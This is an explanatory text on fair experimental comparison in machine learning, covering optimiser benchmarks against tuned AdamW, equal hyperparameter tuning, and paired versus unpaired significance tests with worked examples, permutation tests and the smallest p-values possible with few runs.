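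Developers have often claimed that their new optimisers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW with ten alternatives after tuning all eleven by the same procedure. They trained models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on amounts of text ranging from the standard 20 or so tokens per parameter to eight times that.

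The tuning had three phases:

1. They started near the settings in each optimiser's original paper and changed one setting at a time, trying every value on a grid. They kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until nothing improved by that much. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data.
2. For six further combinations, they re-tuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with model size or amount of data.
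3. They fitted curves to these results to predict good settings for 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW at that size found settings only 0.003 better than the predicted ones.

Wen and colleagues measured an optimiser's speedup by estimating how many tokens AdamW would need to match its final loss. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens to match the loss the other optimiser reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

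Weak baselines explained much of the claimed advantage. Several papers had used a learning rate of 0.0006 from the GPT-3 recipe. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters, as large a speedup as many developers had claimed for their own optimisers.

No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The fastest, including Muon and Soap, multiply gradients by matrices instead of scaling each entry separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models below 520 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

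Giving every optimiser the same settings would not have been fair either. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero, was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

Rankings also flipped during training, and some loss curves crossed more than once as the learning rate fell. Muon was best with up to four times the standard amount of data, but Soap and another matrix-based optimiser, Kron, overtook it at eight times.

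The speedup of 1.1 is less certain than the finding about weak baselines. At 1.2 billion parameters and the standard amount of data, the appendix lists 20 configurations for AdamW but only two for Muon and one for Soap. With eight times the data, it lists one run of each, with losses of 2.752 for AdamW, 2.748 for Muon and 2.749 for Soap. The 0.004 gap between AdamW and Muon corresponds to roughly 10 per cent more data. But in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the loss of a much smaller model varied with a standard deviation of about 0.008 when only the seed changed. If larger models vary even half as much, one run of each optimiser cannot reliably distinguish a speedup of 1.1 from none.

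### A benchmark of 2,900 models

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), another large comparison, produced a different ranking. Semenov and colleagues trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 GPU-hours. For each optimiser, model size and batch size, they tuned the settings on runs of roughly the standard length and generally reused them for longer runs.

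This saved compute, but the best settings sometimes changed. When they re-tuned their smallest model for eight times as many tokens, 0.95, a common value for one of AdamW's averaging settings, did worse than 0.999. Reusing settings from short runs could therefore have made AdamW look worse in long ones.

Semenov and colleagues found that the best optimisers at 720 million parameters were MARS and AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. Wen and colleagues had not tested AdEMAMix, but they had found Muon faster than MARS. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size and suggest that small batches favour MARS. But in Semenov and colleagues' experiments, MARS did poorly with small batches and improved with larger ones, which contradicts this explanation.

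Wen and colleagues also mention tuning, which is a more plausible cause. They found that the best learning rates for their 520-million-parameter model were between 0.004 and 0.008. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 at 720 million parameters. They carried these rates over from smaller models and did not retune them for some optimisers. Even thousands of training runs do not establish a reliable ranking if the search misses the best learning rates.

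### AlgoPerf: one configuration for nine tasks

The AlgoPerf benchmark holds a separate contest for each tuning rule. Developers submit training algorithms, and the organisers run them on nine tasks, such as speech recognition and translation, with fixed networks and hardware. The score depends on how quickly an algorithm reaches a target on the validation data.

In the external-tuning contest, developers supply one set of search ranges for all tasks. The organisers sample several configurations from it and count only the best one on each task. In the self-tuning contest, an algorithm must use one configuration for all nine tasks, apart from the batch size. It gets 1.5 times as much time, but any tuning it does during training counts against it.

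*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 self-tuning entries. Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages the weights over training instead of lowering the learning rate, came first and reached six of the nine targets. An entry named AdEMAMix came second. Its developers had set the slow average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000, so the entry was little more than a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the slow average came twelfth.

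Two entries for Muon scored 0.28 and 0.42. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one element at a time to explain the difference. Faster software accounted for 0.03 of it and better settings for 0.11.

They also tried 100 random configurations of each of four optimisers on all nine tasks. NAdamW is a variant of AdamW, and DiLoCo combines AdamW with a second, slower cycle of updates. In the table, a score of 2 means the optimiser needed half the allowed time on average.

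| Optimiser | Settings searched | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 5 | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.58 | 1.40 |

NAdamW is best if users need one configuration for every task, and Muon is clearly best if they can tune for each task. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo had the highest expected score, because only 1 per cent of its configurations did very badly, compared with 70 to 85 per cent for the others. NAdamW had the fewest settings, but 70 per cent of its configurations did very badly, so the number of settings is only a rough guide to how hard a method is to tune.

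The scores in the table are somewhat optimistic because Kasimbeg and colleagues chose the best configurations using the same nine tasks and estimated finishing times for some runs that had not reached the target.

### When a full search costs too much

Most researchers do not have 30,000 GPU-hours for a comparison. Bolatov and colleagues used about 1,400 to compare seven optimisers on four tasks with diffusion models, which learn to reconstruct data from corrupted versions. Each optimiser got 100 trials on two of the tasks and 50 on the others. A trial lasted at most a fifth as long as a full run, and the program stopped poor trials early. Bolatov and colleagues then retrained each optimiser's best configuration at full length with three seeds. AdamW did worse than at least one alternative on two of the four tasks, and no optimiser was best on all four.

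The 100-trial search took up to 20 full runs' worth of compute, compared with three for the final scores. When a chosen value lay at the edge of its range, the search was repeated with a wider range, but ten values remained at an edge. The best value may lie outside the range in such cases, so it is worth checking for edge values with both methods.

Short trials can also miss problems that appear late. On one language task, the settings chosen for Lion made training break down after step 15,000 in two of three full runs. Each trial on that task lasted only about 6,000 steps.

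Tuning on a smaller model has a similar risk, because the best settings can change with size. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tuned four optimisers on a model with 190 million parameters and then trained models of up to 1.4 billion. Muon, SOAP and the related optimiser Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size when the researchers adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by rules derived for each optimiser. Most of the advantage disappeared when they left the settings unchanged. Applying a rule that works well for AdamW to Muon cut its speedup to below 1.1 times on the largest model.

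These results suggest that poorly transferred settings caused part of the decline that Wen, Hall and colleagues found. In their later phases, they re-tuned AdamW's weight decay but not Muon's. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, also connects the decline with constant weight decay. Their remedy, Hyperball, fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of its updates. On models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was 20 to 30 per cent faster with Hyperball than with weight decay. But Hyperball changes the method, so this does not establish how fast ordinary Muon would be with better settings.

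Qiu, Chen and colleagues checked their transferred settings by doubling and halving them on the larger models, which never improved the result. A researcher who can run only one or two such checks should run the same ones on both methods. If doubling the baseline's learning rate improves its score, the small-scale search has put the baseline at a disadvantage.

A researcher with enough computing time for ten full runs could set aside some data for tuning before drawing the splits, so that no tuning case later appears in a test set. Ten trials of each method at a tenth of the full length would take as much time as two full runs, leaving enough for four splits instead of five. Losing a split makes the estimate less precise, but without any search, B's lead could come entirely from better settings. The researcher could instead keep all five splits, use published settings for both methods, and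 limit the claim to the two methods with those settings.

Readers need to know how much tuning each method received. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. About 74 per cent gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10 per cent stated the number of trials and 8 per cent gave the search ranges. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) recommends also reporting the compute spent on tuning each method and the settings that failed. The number of trials should include informal ones made while developing B, because a researcher who spent weeks adjusting B on the same task has tuned it much more than the final ten trials alone would.

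## Paired and unpaired tests on the same results

Suppose the researcher has tuned A and B equally and finished the ten runs. B leads by 1.1 points on average, but that lead might be luck. Two standard tests give very different results. Welch's test, which treats the two columns of scores as separate samples, gives p = 0.31. The paired t-test, which uses only the difference between B and A in each row, gives p = 0.02.

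Both tests divide the average lead by its standard error and compare the result, t, with the values that chance would produce. They differ mainly in how they calculate the standard error.

### The variance of a difference

In one row of the table, let a be the amount by which A's score differs from A's expected score, and let b be the same for B. Chance then shifts the difference between the two scores by b − a, and

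(b − a)² = a² + b² − 2ab.

Over endless repetitions, a² averages to the variance of A's scores, σ_A², and b² to the variance of B's, σ_B². The average of ab is the covariance of the two scores. The variance of the difference is therefore

Var(B − A) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to do well in the same rows, zero if their scores are unrelated, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Dividing the covariance by σ_Aσ_B gives the correlation ρ, which lies between −1 and 1. With n independent rows, the variance of the average difference is Var(B − A)/n.

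If both methods have the same variance σ², the formula simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ). Uncorrelated scores would give 2σ², which is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). *Geographic pair-matching in large-scale cluster randomized trials* uses this factor to measure how much a field trial gains by matching groups of people by location. Pairing reduces the standard error as much as doubling the number of runs would at ρ = 0.5, and as much as running ten times as many would at ρ = 0.9.

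Williams explains the correlation by modeling each score as the sum of an overall level, a method effect, a row effect, and a residual. A split with many hard test cases has a negative row effect, which lowers both scores. Subtracting A's score from B's removes the overall level and the row effect, leaving the difference between the method effects plus the difference between the residuals. In this model, ρ is the share of a score's variance that comes from row effects.

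The residuals include random variation from each training run and any tendency of a split to favor one method. Pairing does not remove that tendency, nor should it, because the next split might favor the other method.

### The ten scores analysed both ways

Welch's test assumes that the two columns are independent, so it leaves out the covariance. The variances of the scores are 2.725 for A and 2.525 for B, and the standard error of the lead is

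√(2.725/5 + 2.525/5) = √1.05 = 1.02 points.

Dividing the lead of 1.1 by this gives t = 1.07. How unusual that is depends on the degrees of freedom, a measure of how much data went into estimating the standard error. Welch's formula for them is

(V_A + V_B)²/[V_A²/(n − 1) + V_B²/(n − 1)],

where V_A and V_B are the squared standard errors of the two means. With V_A = 0.545, V_B = 0.505 and n = 5, this gives 8.0.

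The paired t-test uses the five differences, 0.6, 1.9, 1.4, 0.3 and 1.3, which have a variance of 0.415. The standard error of their mean is 0.29 points, as calculated earlier, so t is 3.8 with four degrees of freedom.

The two standard errors differ because A's and B's results covary. Multiplying A's and B's deviations from their means in each row gives 1.50, 1.28, 3.78, 3.08 and 0.03. These products add up to 9.67, so the covariance is 9.67/4 = 2.4175 and the correlation is 0.92. The variance formula then gives 2.725 + 2.525 − 2 × 2.4175 = 0.415, as before.

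| | Welch's test | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of B | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Standard error | 1.02 | 0.29 |
| Degrees of freedom | 8.0 | 4 |
| t | 1.07 | 3.82 |
| p | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 95% interval for the lead | −1.3 to 3.5 | 0.3 to 1.9 |

A 95 per cent interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true difference in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. Its half-width is the standard error times a multiplier, which is 2.31 for 8 degrees of freedom and 2.78 for 4.

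Many researchers instead plot a separate interval for each method and check whether the two overlap. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this check often misses real differences. Given the spread in the ten scores, B would need a lead of 4.0 points for the intervals not to overlap. It would need 2.4 points for a significant result with Welch's test and only 0.8 with the paired t-test.

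To reach a standard error of 0.29 with unrelated runs, the researcher would need about 63 runs of each method. But five rows give only a rough estimate of the correlation (the usual 95 per cent interval is about 0.2 to 0.99), so the benefit of pairing could be much smaller in another experiment of this kind.

Both tests also assume that the rows are independent, but repeated splits of one data set overlap. If each test set holds a fifth of the data, Nadeau and Bengio's correction for this overlap raises the paired standard error to 0.43 points, which gives p = 0.06 and an interval from −0.1 to 2.3. The evidence for B is therefore weaker than the uncorrected paired test suggests, though still much stronger than Welch's test suggests.

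### When pairing is legitimate

A paired test is legitimate if the researcher matched the runs without using their scores, usually by giving both runs in a pair the same split, seed or environment. Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (1935) illustrates this with Charles Darwin's comparison of 15 pairs of maize plants, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant. By Fisher's account, the two plants in a pair had germinated at the same time and grew in the same pot, so they had much the same soil and light.

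Fisher uses the example to show that conditions need to be uniform only within a pair. Different pairs can grow in different soils without making the comparison less precise. An experimenter can therefore detect small differences and still collect many observations, which usually requires varied conditions. For A and B, this means using the same split and seed within a row and new ones in every row.

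Fisher's one criticism of Darwin's procedure is that Darwin did not toss a coin to decide which plant in each pair got which place. If every cross-fertilised plant had stood on the west side of its pot, better light there could have favoured all of them. The effect would have looked like an advantage of cross-fertilisation, and the variation between pairs would not have revealed the bias.

The same could happen if all of A's runs went to one computer cluster and all of B's to another. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the cluster alone could change a model's score by several points. Training both methods in each row on the same machine avoids the problem. If that is impossible, the researcher can toss a coin for each row to decide which method gets which machine.

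Whether runs form pairs depends on how the experiment was run. *Fisher's randomization test and Darwin's data* argues from Darwin's own description that his maize plants were not truly paired. On that reading, Fisher's test is sound but does not suit the experiment he used to explain it.

### What a shared split or seed does

When two methods share a split, their scores usually rise and fall together, because hard test cases or unrepresentative training data hurt both. Bouthillier and colleagues found that drawing new data caused more variation than any other source, so the shared effect that a paired test removes is often large. A shared environment can also make scores move together for agents that learn by trial and error. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, a seed puts the agent in a difficult starting position, and both algorithms do badly but their ranking does not change.

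Sharing the training seed is less reliable, because a method with extra weights draws more random numbers and shifts every later draw, as in Thomas's experiments. Patterson and colleagues note that this shift can also start two agents in different positions, and they recommend separate seeds for the agent and the environment.

Separate seeds may not be enough if the agents' actions change which random events occur. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCC*, studied this problem in card games, comparing possible actions from the same starting position. After two different actions, the fifth random number might deal a card in one game but be used for something else in the other. They therefore tied each number to a particular event, such as the first public card of the second round, instead of to its place in the sequence. When comparing agents, a researcher could similarly derive the map for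 episode 12 from the environment seed and the number 12, so that both agents get the same map however many random numbers they have already used.

In Leduc, a small poker game, comparing two actions under the same starting deal and later chance events reduced the variance of the difference between them by 56 per cent over 100,000 comparisons. This was measured on single games during training, so the final scores of two complete training runs may not correlate as strongly.

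Training itself can also weaken the correlation between runs that share seeds. For CIFAR-10, Summers and Dinneen reported a standard deviation of 0.22 points with every seed fixed and 0.26 when everything varied. The seeds therefore determined only about 1 − 0.22²/0.26² = 28 per cent of the variance, so two runs of the same method with the same seeds should have a correlation of about 0.28. The corresponding correlation from Morin and Willetts's experiment is 0.45. Two different methods would probably correlate even less, because changing the method disturbs training far more than rounding does. These figures come from small image networks, and the correlation could be higher where training is more stable or the seed also sets the environment.

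Starting both methods from the same partly trained model leaves less time for the runs to diverge. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), a paper on language agents, includes comparisons in which two methods each make a single update to the same model. Such a comparison can be precise, but it measures only the effect of one update and may not predict which method produces the better final model.

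### When pairing costs more than it gains

If the scores in a row are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the standard error, but it still lowers the degrees of freedom. With n runs of each method, the paired test has n − 1 degrees of freedom and an ordinary unpaired test has 2n − 2, as *Correcting Two-Sample z and t Tests for Correlation* notes. Fewer degrees of freedom mean a larger multiplier and a wider interval. The last column of the table gives the correlation at which the smaller standard error offsets the larger multiplier, assuming equal variances.

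| Runs of each method | Multiplier, paired | Multiplier, unpaired | Break-even correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.78 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.02 | 0.06 |

If the results within each pair are uncorrelated, a paired test on five pairs typically gives an interval about 20 per cent wider than an unpaired test would. With three pairs, it is 55 per cent wider. A researcher who can run each method only three times therefore needs good reason to expect a strong correlation before pairing the runs, such as a shared split of a small data set.

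Fradette, Keselman and colleagues (2003), in *Conventional And Robust Paired And Independent-Samples t Tests*, cite Vonesh's earlier threshold of 0.25 for the correlation between paired results, above which the paired test has more power. Based on the table, no single threshold appears to suit every number of runs.

These thresholds can help the researcher decide whether to share splits or seeds when planning the experiment. They don't justify an unpaired test once the runs have shared splits or seeds, because even a weak correlation violates that test's assumption of independence.

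Sharing environment seeds makes the comparison less precise when the two agents' results are negatively correlated. Suppose the seed determines whether a maze has long corridors or open rooms, and one agent does well in corridors while the other does well in rooms. Each maze then favours one agent and handicaps the other, which exaggerates the differences between their results. At ρ = −0.3, the standard error is 14 per cent larger than with separately drawn mazes. Hu and colleagues measure in advance whether sharing helps, and use independent random numbers unless the benefit is clear.

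### Shared seeds in a simulated economy

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the correlation between runs with shared seeds in a simulated economy where a government learns to set taxes while 100 households learn how much to work and save. Sharma trained this system with and without a universal basic income, a payment to every household in an amount the government also learns to set. Both versions used the same 22 seeds, giving 44 runs per goal, for three goals: raising economic output, reducing inequality, and doing both.

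The correlation between the two versions was 0.92 to 0.99 for output per person and 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality. The table shows the estimated effects of basic income when the government pursued both goals. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Paired 95% interval | Unpaired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth inequality | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
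| Income inequality | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Output per person (hundred thousands) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |
| Taxes as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

Both columns of intervals use the same 44 runs and have the same estimates, and only the analysis differs. The unpaired intervals approximate what 44 runs with unrelated seeds would have given. For output, pairing made the interval about a tenth as wide. Even at the lowest correlation, 0.68, it made the interval 42 per cent narrower, close to the 44 per cent that the variance formula predicts.

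Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few distinct tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that adding basic income changes the outcome only slightly within that regime. In support, the typical difference in output between two runs with the same seed was less than 15 per cent of the variation across seeds, but for wealth inequality it was 50 to 70 per cent.

This explanation also suggests why other experiments may benefit less from pairing. The two versions used the same learning algorithm and settings and differed mainly in one additional policy choice. Two methods with different architectures might not settle into the same regime from the same seed. Sharma acknowledges that the evidence comes from one simulator and that pairing may help less when methods use the seed for different purposes.

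Sharma's economic conclusions are less secure than the result about pairing. Sharma reports in the text that income inequality was lower when the government pursued both goals and also when it aimed only to reduce inequality. But for the second case, the estimate in the appendix is an increase of 0.002, with a paired interval from −0.021 to 0.026. Sharma also states that pairing loses no efficiency at zero correlation. This is true of the variance, but pairing still widens the interval, by about 3 per cent with 22 pairs and 20 per cent with five.

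### The dispute in reinforcement learning

Guides to reinforcement learning disagree about whether to pair runs. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) state that the scores of two algorithms are independent and not paired, and they recommend Welch's test, as they did in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018). Patterson and colleagues recommend sharing seeds, using a paired t-test and reporting an interval for the difference.

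Colas and colleagues assume that runs are unpaired but do not argue against sharing seeds. They compared statistical tests by drawing two sets of scores independently, some from mathematical distributions and some from 192 real runs of each of two algorithms. Their results therefore support Welch's test for independent runs but do not show whether sharing seeds would make the comparison more precise.

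They insist that every run should have a different seed, because the seed is not a setting to tune. Pairing is compatible with this. In the ten-score table, each method has five different seeds, and the seeds are not tuned for either method.

Patterson and colleagues support their advice with an example from Mountain Car, in which an agent must drive an underpowered car up a hill. Early in training, the learning curves of two algorithms look almost the same when each has its own interval. Plotting their difference with a single interval gives a clearer picture. The example shows that pairing can help but not how often, and Sharma's measurements add only one more environment.

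Much of the disagreement disappears once the researcher has decided whether the runs will share seeds. Welch's test suits runs with unrelated seeds, and the paired t-test suits runs that share them. There is a strong case for sharing the environment's random events, because a hard map or starting position often affects both agents. The case is weaker for the agent's own seed, since training may soon erase its effect.

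Some recent work on language models pairs runs by training seed. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* uses eight shared seeds and averages over all test questions before comparing methods. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models with random rewards, averages each seed's scores from several points in training before calculating differences. Each seed then contributes one difference to the comparison, regardless of the number of questions or measurements. Treating every question as a separate pair would repeat the error of counting 500 episodes from five runs as 500 runs.

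### Pairing by rank after the runs

One misuse of the paired test is to train the two methods independently and then pair their scores by rank, best with best and worst with worst. This pairing gives the highest correlation the scores allow, and therefore the smallest standard error. It reduces the spread of the differences without making the two means any less uncertain, so the test greatly understates the uncertainty.

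Suppose the researcher trains A five more times with unrelated splits and seeds, and calls these runs a new method. The second row of scores is invented.

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original runs | 70.1 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| A, new runs | 70.9 | 72.0 | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
| Difference | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

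A paired t-test on the sorted scores gives t = 11 and p below 0.001, although both rows come from the same method. Welch's test gives p = 0.52.

The statistician Francis Galton made this mistake before the t-test existed. Darwin had asked him to examine the maize measurements, and Galton sorted each group by height before comparing them. This paired the tallest cross-fertilised plants with the tallest self-fertilised ones, and Galton confidently declared the cross-fertilised plants superior. Fisher calls this a major error. With the original pairs, the average difference was 2.6 inches and t was 2.148, barely above the 2.145 needed for p below 0.05.

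Shuffling the rows at random would not favour either method, but it would make the result depend on an arbitrary choice. Five runs of each method can be paired in 120 ways. A researcher who tries several pairings and reports the most convincing result is doing much the same as sorting.

### Ignoring a planned pairing

The opposite mistake is to match the runs and then analyse them as if they were unrelated. *Common mistakes involving the (paired) t-test* describes an experiment in which every participant supplied data under both conditions, and calls using a two-sample test there an egregious error.

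Fradette and colleagues simulated the consequences, repeating each scenario 10,000 times. They drew skewed data for two groups with equal means, using sample sizes from 10 to 80. The table shows how often each test gave a false positive when the intended rate was 5 per cent.

| Correlation | Unpaired t-test | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 11.6 to 14.3% | 6.0 to 9.3% |
| −0.1 | 7.1 to 9.1% | 5.9 to 7.8% |
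| 0 | 4.2 to 4.8% | 3.9 to 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.5 to 4.3% | 4.2 to 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.7% | 4.0 to 4.7% |

The variance formula explains the unpaired results. At a correlation of 0.5, the unpaired standard error is too large by a factor of √2, so a difference has to be much larger than it should be to reach significance. At −0.5, the standard error is too small, and the test too often finds chance differences significant.

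The inflated standard error that lowers the false-positive rate to 0.6 per cent also makes real differences harder to detect. This matters most when a researcher hopes to find no difference, for example to argue that a method that uses less compute is as good as one that uses more. Applied to the ten scores, Welch's test would let A's developer report that B's lead was "not significant", even though B scored higher in every row.

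### Why the choice must come before the results

If two methods are equally good and their scores are unrelated, the paired and unpaired tests each give a false positive about 5 per cent of the time. A researcher who runs both tests and reports the smaller p-value raises that rate, which could be as high as 10 per cent.

Using the observed correlation to choose the test does not solve the problem. Two unrelated columns of five scores have a correlation above 0.5 about one time in five. The differences then happen to vary little, so the paired standard error is likely to be too small. A rule that uses the paired test only when the correlation looks high would apply it in these cases.

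Fisher argues that if an experiment allows a valid estimate of error, "its structure must completely determine the statistical procedure". Otherwise another equally valid analysis might give a different result, with no way to decide which to believe. In the ten scores, the two runs in each row share a split and a seed, so the paired analysis follows from the design and would still be the right one if it had given the larger p-value.

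The plan should therefore state which runs form a pair, what they share, which test will compare them and how missing runs will be handled. If a power cut stops B's run on split 3 and the researcher cannot repeat it, they should leave out the whole row and report the omission rather than fill the gap with a run from another split or an estimated score. Galton included estimated heights for plants that had died before Darwin measured them, and Fisher considered this far beyond what the data could justify.

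## How tests behave with few runs, and how many to pay for

The paired t-test gave p = 0.02 for the ten scores. It assumes that the differences between B and A are normally distributed, and five differences are far too few to check this. Some tests avoid the assumption by comparing the observed result with every result the same scores could have given if the labels "A" and "B" had been assigned differently. With ten runs, there are few enough possible results to count them all.

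### Counting arrangements

Suppose methods A and B are interchangeable, so either score in a row could as easily have come from one as from the other. Swapping the two scores in a row reverses the sign of their difference. Five rows give 2⁵ = 32 equally likely combinations of signs, and the sign-flip test calculates the mean difference for each.

| Signs of the differences 0.6, 1.9, 1.4, 0.3 and 1.3 | Mean difference |
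|---|---|
| All plus (the observed result) | 1.10 |
| Minus for 0.3 only | 0.98 |
| Minus for 0.6 only | 0.86 |
| Minus for 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.74 |
| 27 other combinations | −0.98 to 0.58 |
| All minus | −1.10 |

Two of the 32 means are at least as far from zero as the observed one, so p = 2/32 = 0.0625. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, even though B won every row.

A permutation test applies the same idea to unpaired runs. If the ten runs had shared no splits or seeds, any five of the ten scores could have been A's. Of the 252 ways to choose five scores from ten, 76 put the two means at least 1.1 points apart, which gives p = 0.30. Welch's test gave nearly the same value, 0.31, because it also ignores the pairing.

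Rank tests use the order of the scores instead of their values. The Mann–Whitney test, for unpaired runs, counts how often a run of one method beats a run of the other. A wins 7 of the 25 comparisons, and 78 of the 252 arrangements are at least as lopsided, so p = 0.31. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for paired runs, ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks in favour of each method. All five differences favour B, so p is again 0.0625.

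Rank tests keep one collapsed run from dominating the result, but they discard how bad the collapse was. The Mann–Whitney test, for example, checks whether one method's runs tend to score higher than another's. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends rank tests as the default for computing experiments, but warns that Mann–Whitney does not in general compare medians. A method that usually wins narrowly but sometimes fails completely can look better on the Mann–Whitney test and still have the lower mean.

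With 20 runs of each method there are about 138 billion arrangements, so programs draw a random sample of them. If b of m random arrangements are at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is

(b + 1)/(m + 1).

The ones added to b and m count the observed arrangement. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that many programs leave it out and report b/m. In their example with five observations in each group and 100 random arrangements, a result that none of the 100 matches gets a p-value of 0 from b/m and 0.008 from the exact calculation. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves when including the observed arrangement makes such a test exact, meaning its false-positive rate matches the threshold.

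### The smallest possible p-value

These tests give their smallest p-value when every comparison favours the same method. A two-sided test counts both that arrangement and its mirror image, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/2ⁿ for n pairs, or 2/C(2n, n) for n unpaired runs of each method.

| Runs of each method | Smallest p, unpaired | Smallest p, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
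| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

A permutation test can't give p below 0.05 with three unpaired runs of each method or with five pairs, however large the difference. Paired comparisons need more runs of each method to get below 0.05 because the test may swap scores only within a pair. This is no reason to ignore the pairing, because doing so raised the p-value of the ten scores to 0.30.

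A researcher who plans a sign-flip test at the 0.05 threshold needs a sixth pair, and B must then win all six. If B's true win rate is 90 per cent, it will do so with probability 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. The t-test can give smaller p-values because it assumes the shape of the distribution, so its p-value of 0.02 depends on that assumption as well as on the scores.

*Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) compares training methods on three shared seeds and states that its sign test cannot give a p-value below 0.25. It also reports t-intervals.

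Knowing these limits also helps when reading other people's results. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, trained image networks on deliberately difficult computer-generated scenes and measured each network's worst error. With five seeds per method, 13 of their 16 Mann–Whitney tests gave p = 0.0079. This is the smallest p-value possible with five runs against five, so in each of those 13 comparisons every run of the new method beat every run of the baseline. The p-value would be the same whether the margin was small or large.

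### A rule that three seeds can never satisfy

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a rule for researchers who can do only a few runs. They train the baseline and the new method on the same three seeds, and claim an improvement only if a bootstrap interval for the difference lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives p below 0.05. Du tried the rule on six changes to the training of image and text classifiers, most of them expected to add about one point. None of the six counted as an improvement under the rule, which Du presents as welcome caution.

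But three pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.25, so the rule would also reject a gain of 50 points. Some of the printed p-values are 0.24, just below this minimum, because the program sampled sign combinations at random instead of listing all eight. Du expects the rule to detect moderate differences from five seeds onwards, but five pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so the rule would need six seeds.

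The other half of the rule is too lenient. A bootstrap resamples the observed differences with replacement and uses the middle 95 per cent of the resampled means as the interval. If all three differences are positive, every resampled mean is positive too, so the interval excludes zero. For two equally good methods with unrelated scores, this happens one time in eight, whereas a correct 95 per cent interval would lie above zero only one time in 40.

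Du also tested the rule on methods that did not differ, by training the baseline and an identical copy on the same seeds. Each pair of runs gave the same score, so the difference was exactly 0 and p was 1.00. This confirms that the program is repeatable, but it does not show how often the rule would give a false positive. Measuring that requires training the two copies on different seeds, so that their scores can differ by chance.

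There is also no good evidence for Du's view that Welch's test was too optimistic. The test gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003 for two changes to a headline classifier, which improved it by 0.64 and 1.03 points on average. Du had designed both changes to help, so the improvements may well be real.

### Identical algorithms that differed significantly

*How Many Random Seeds?* includes the comparison that Du's check lacked. It compares a program with itself, using five seeds on each side. The program, an implementation of the reinforcement-learning method DDPG, learns to make a simulated robot run. Even though both sides used the same program, Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference in reward ranged from 259 to 1,564.

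One such accident is unsurprising at the 0.05 threshold. In a more informative experiment from the same paper, the researchers repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference between them. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave false positives slightly more than 5 per cent of the time and the bootstrap about 10 per cent.

Bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples for two reasons. Resampling n scores understates their variance by a factor of (n − 1)/n, and the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, whereas a t-test uses a larger multiplier to allow for uncertainty about the spread. For normally distributed scores, these errors together produce about 12 per cent false positives with five runs of each method, 8 per cent with ten and 6 per cent with 20.

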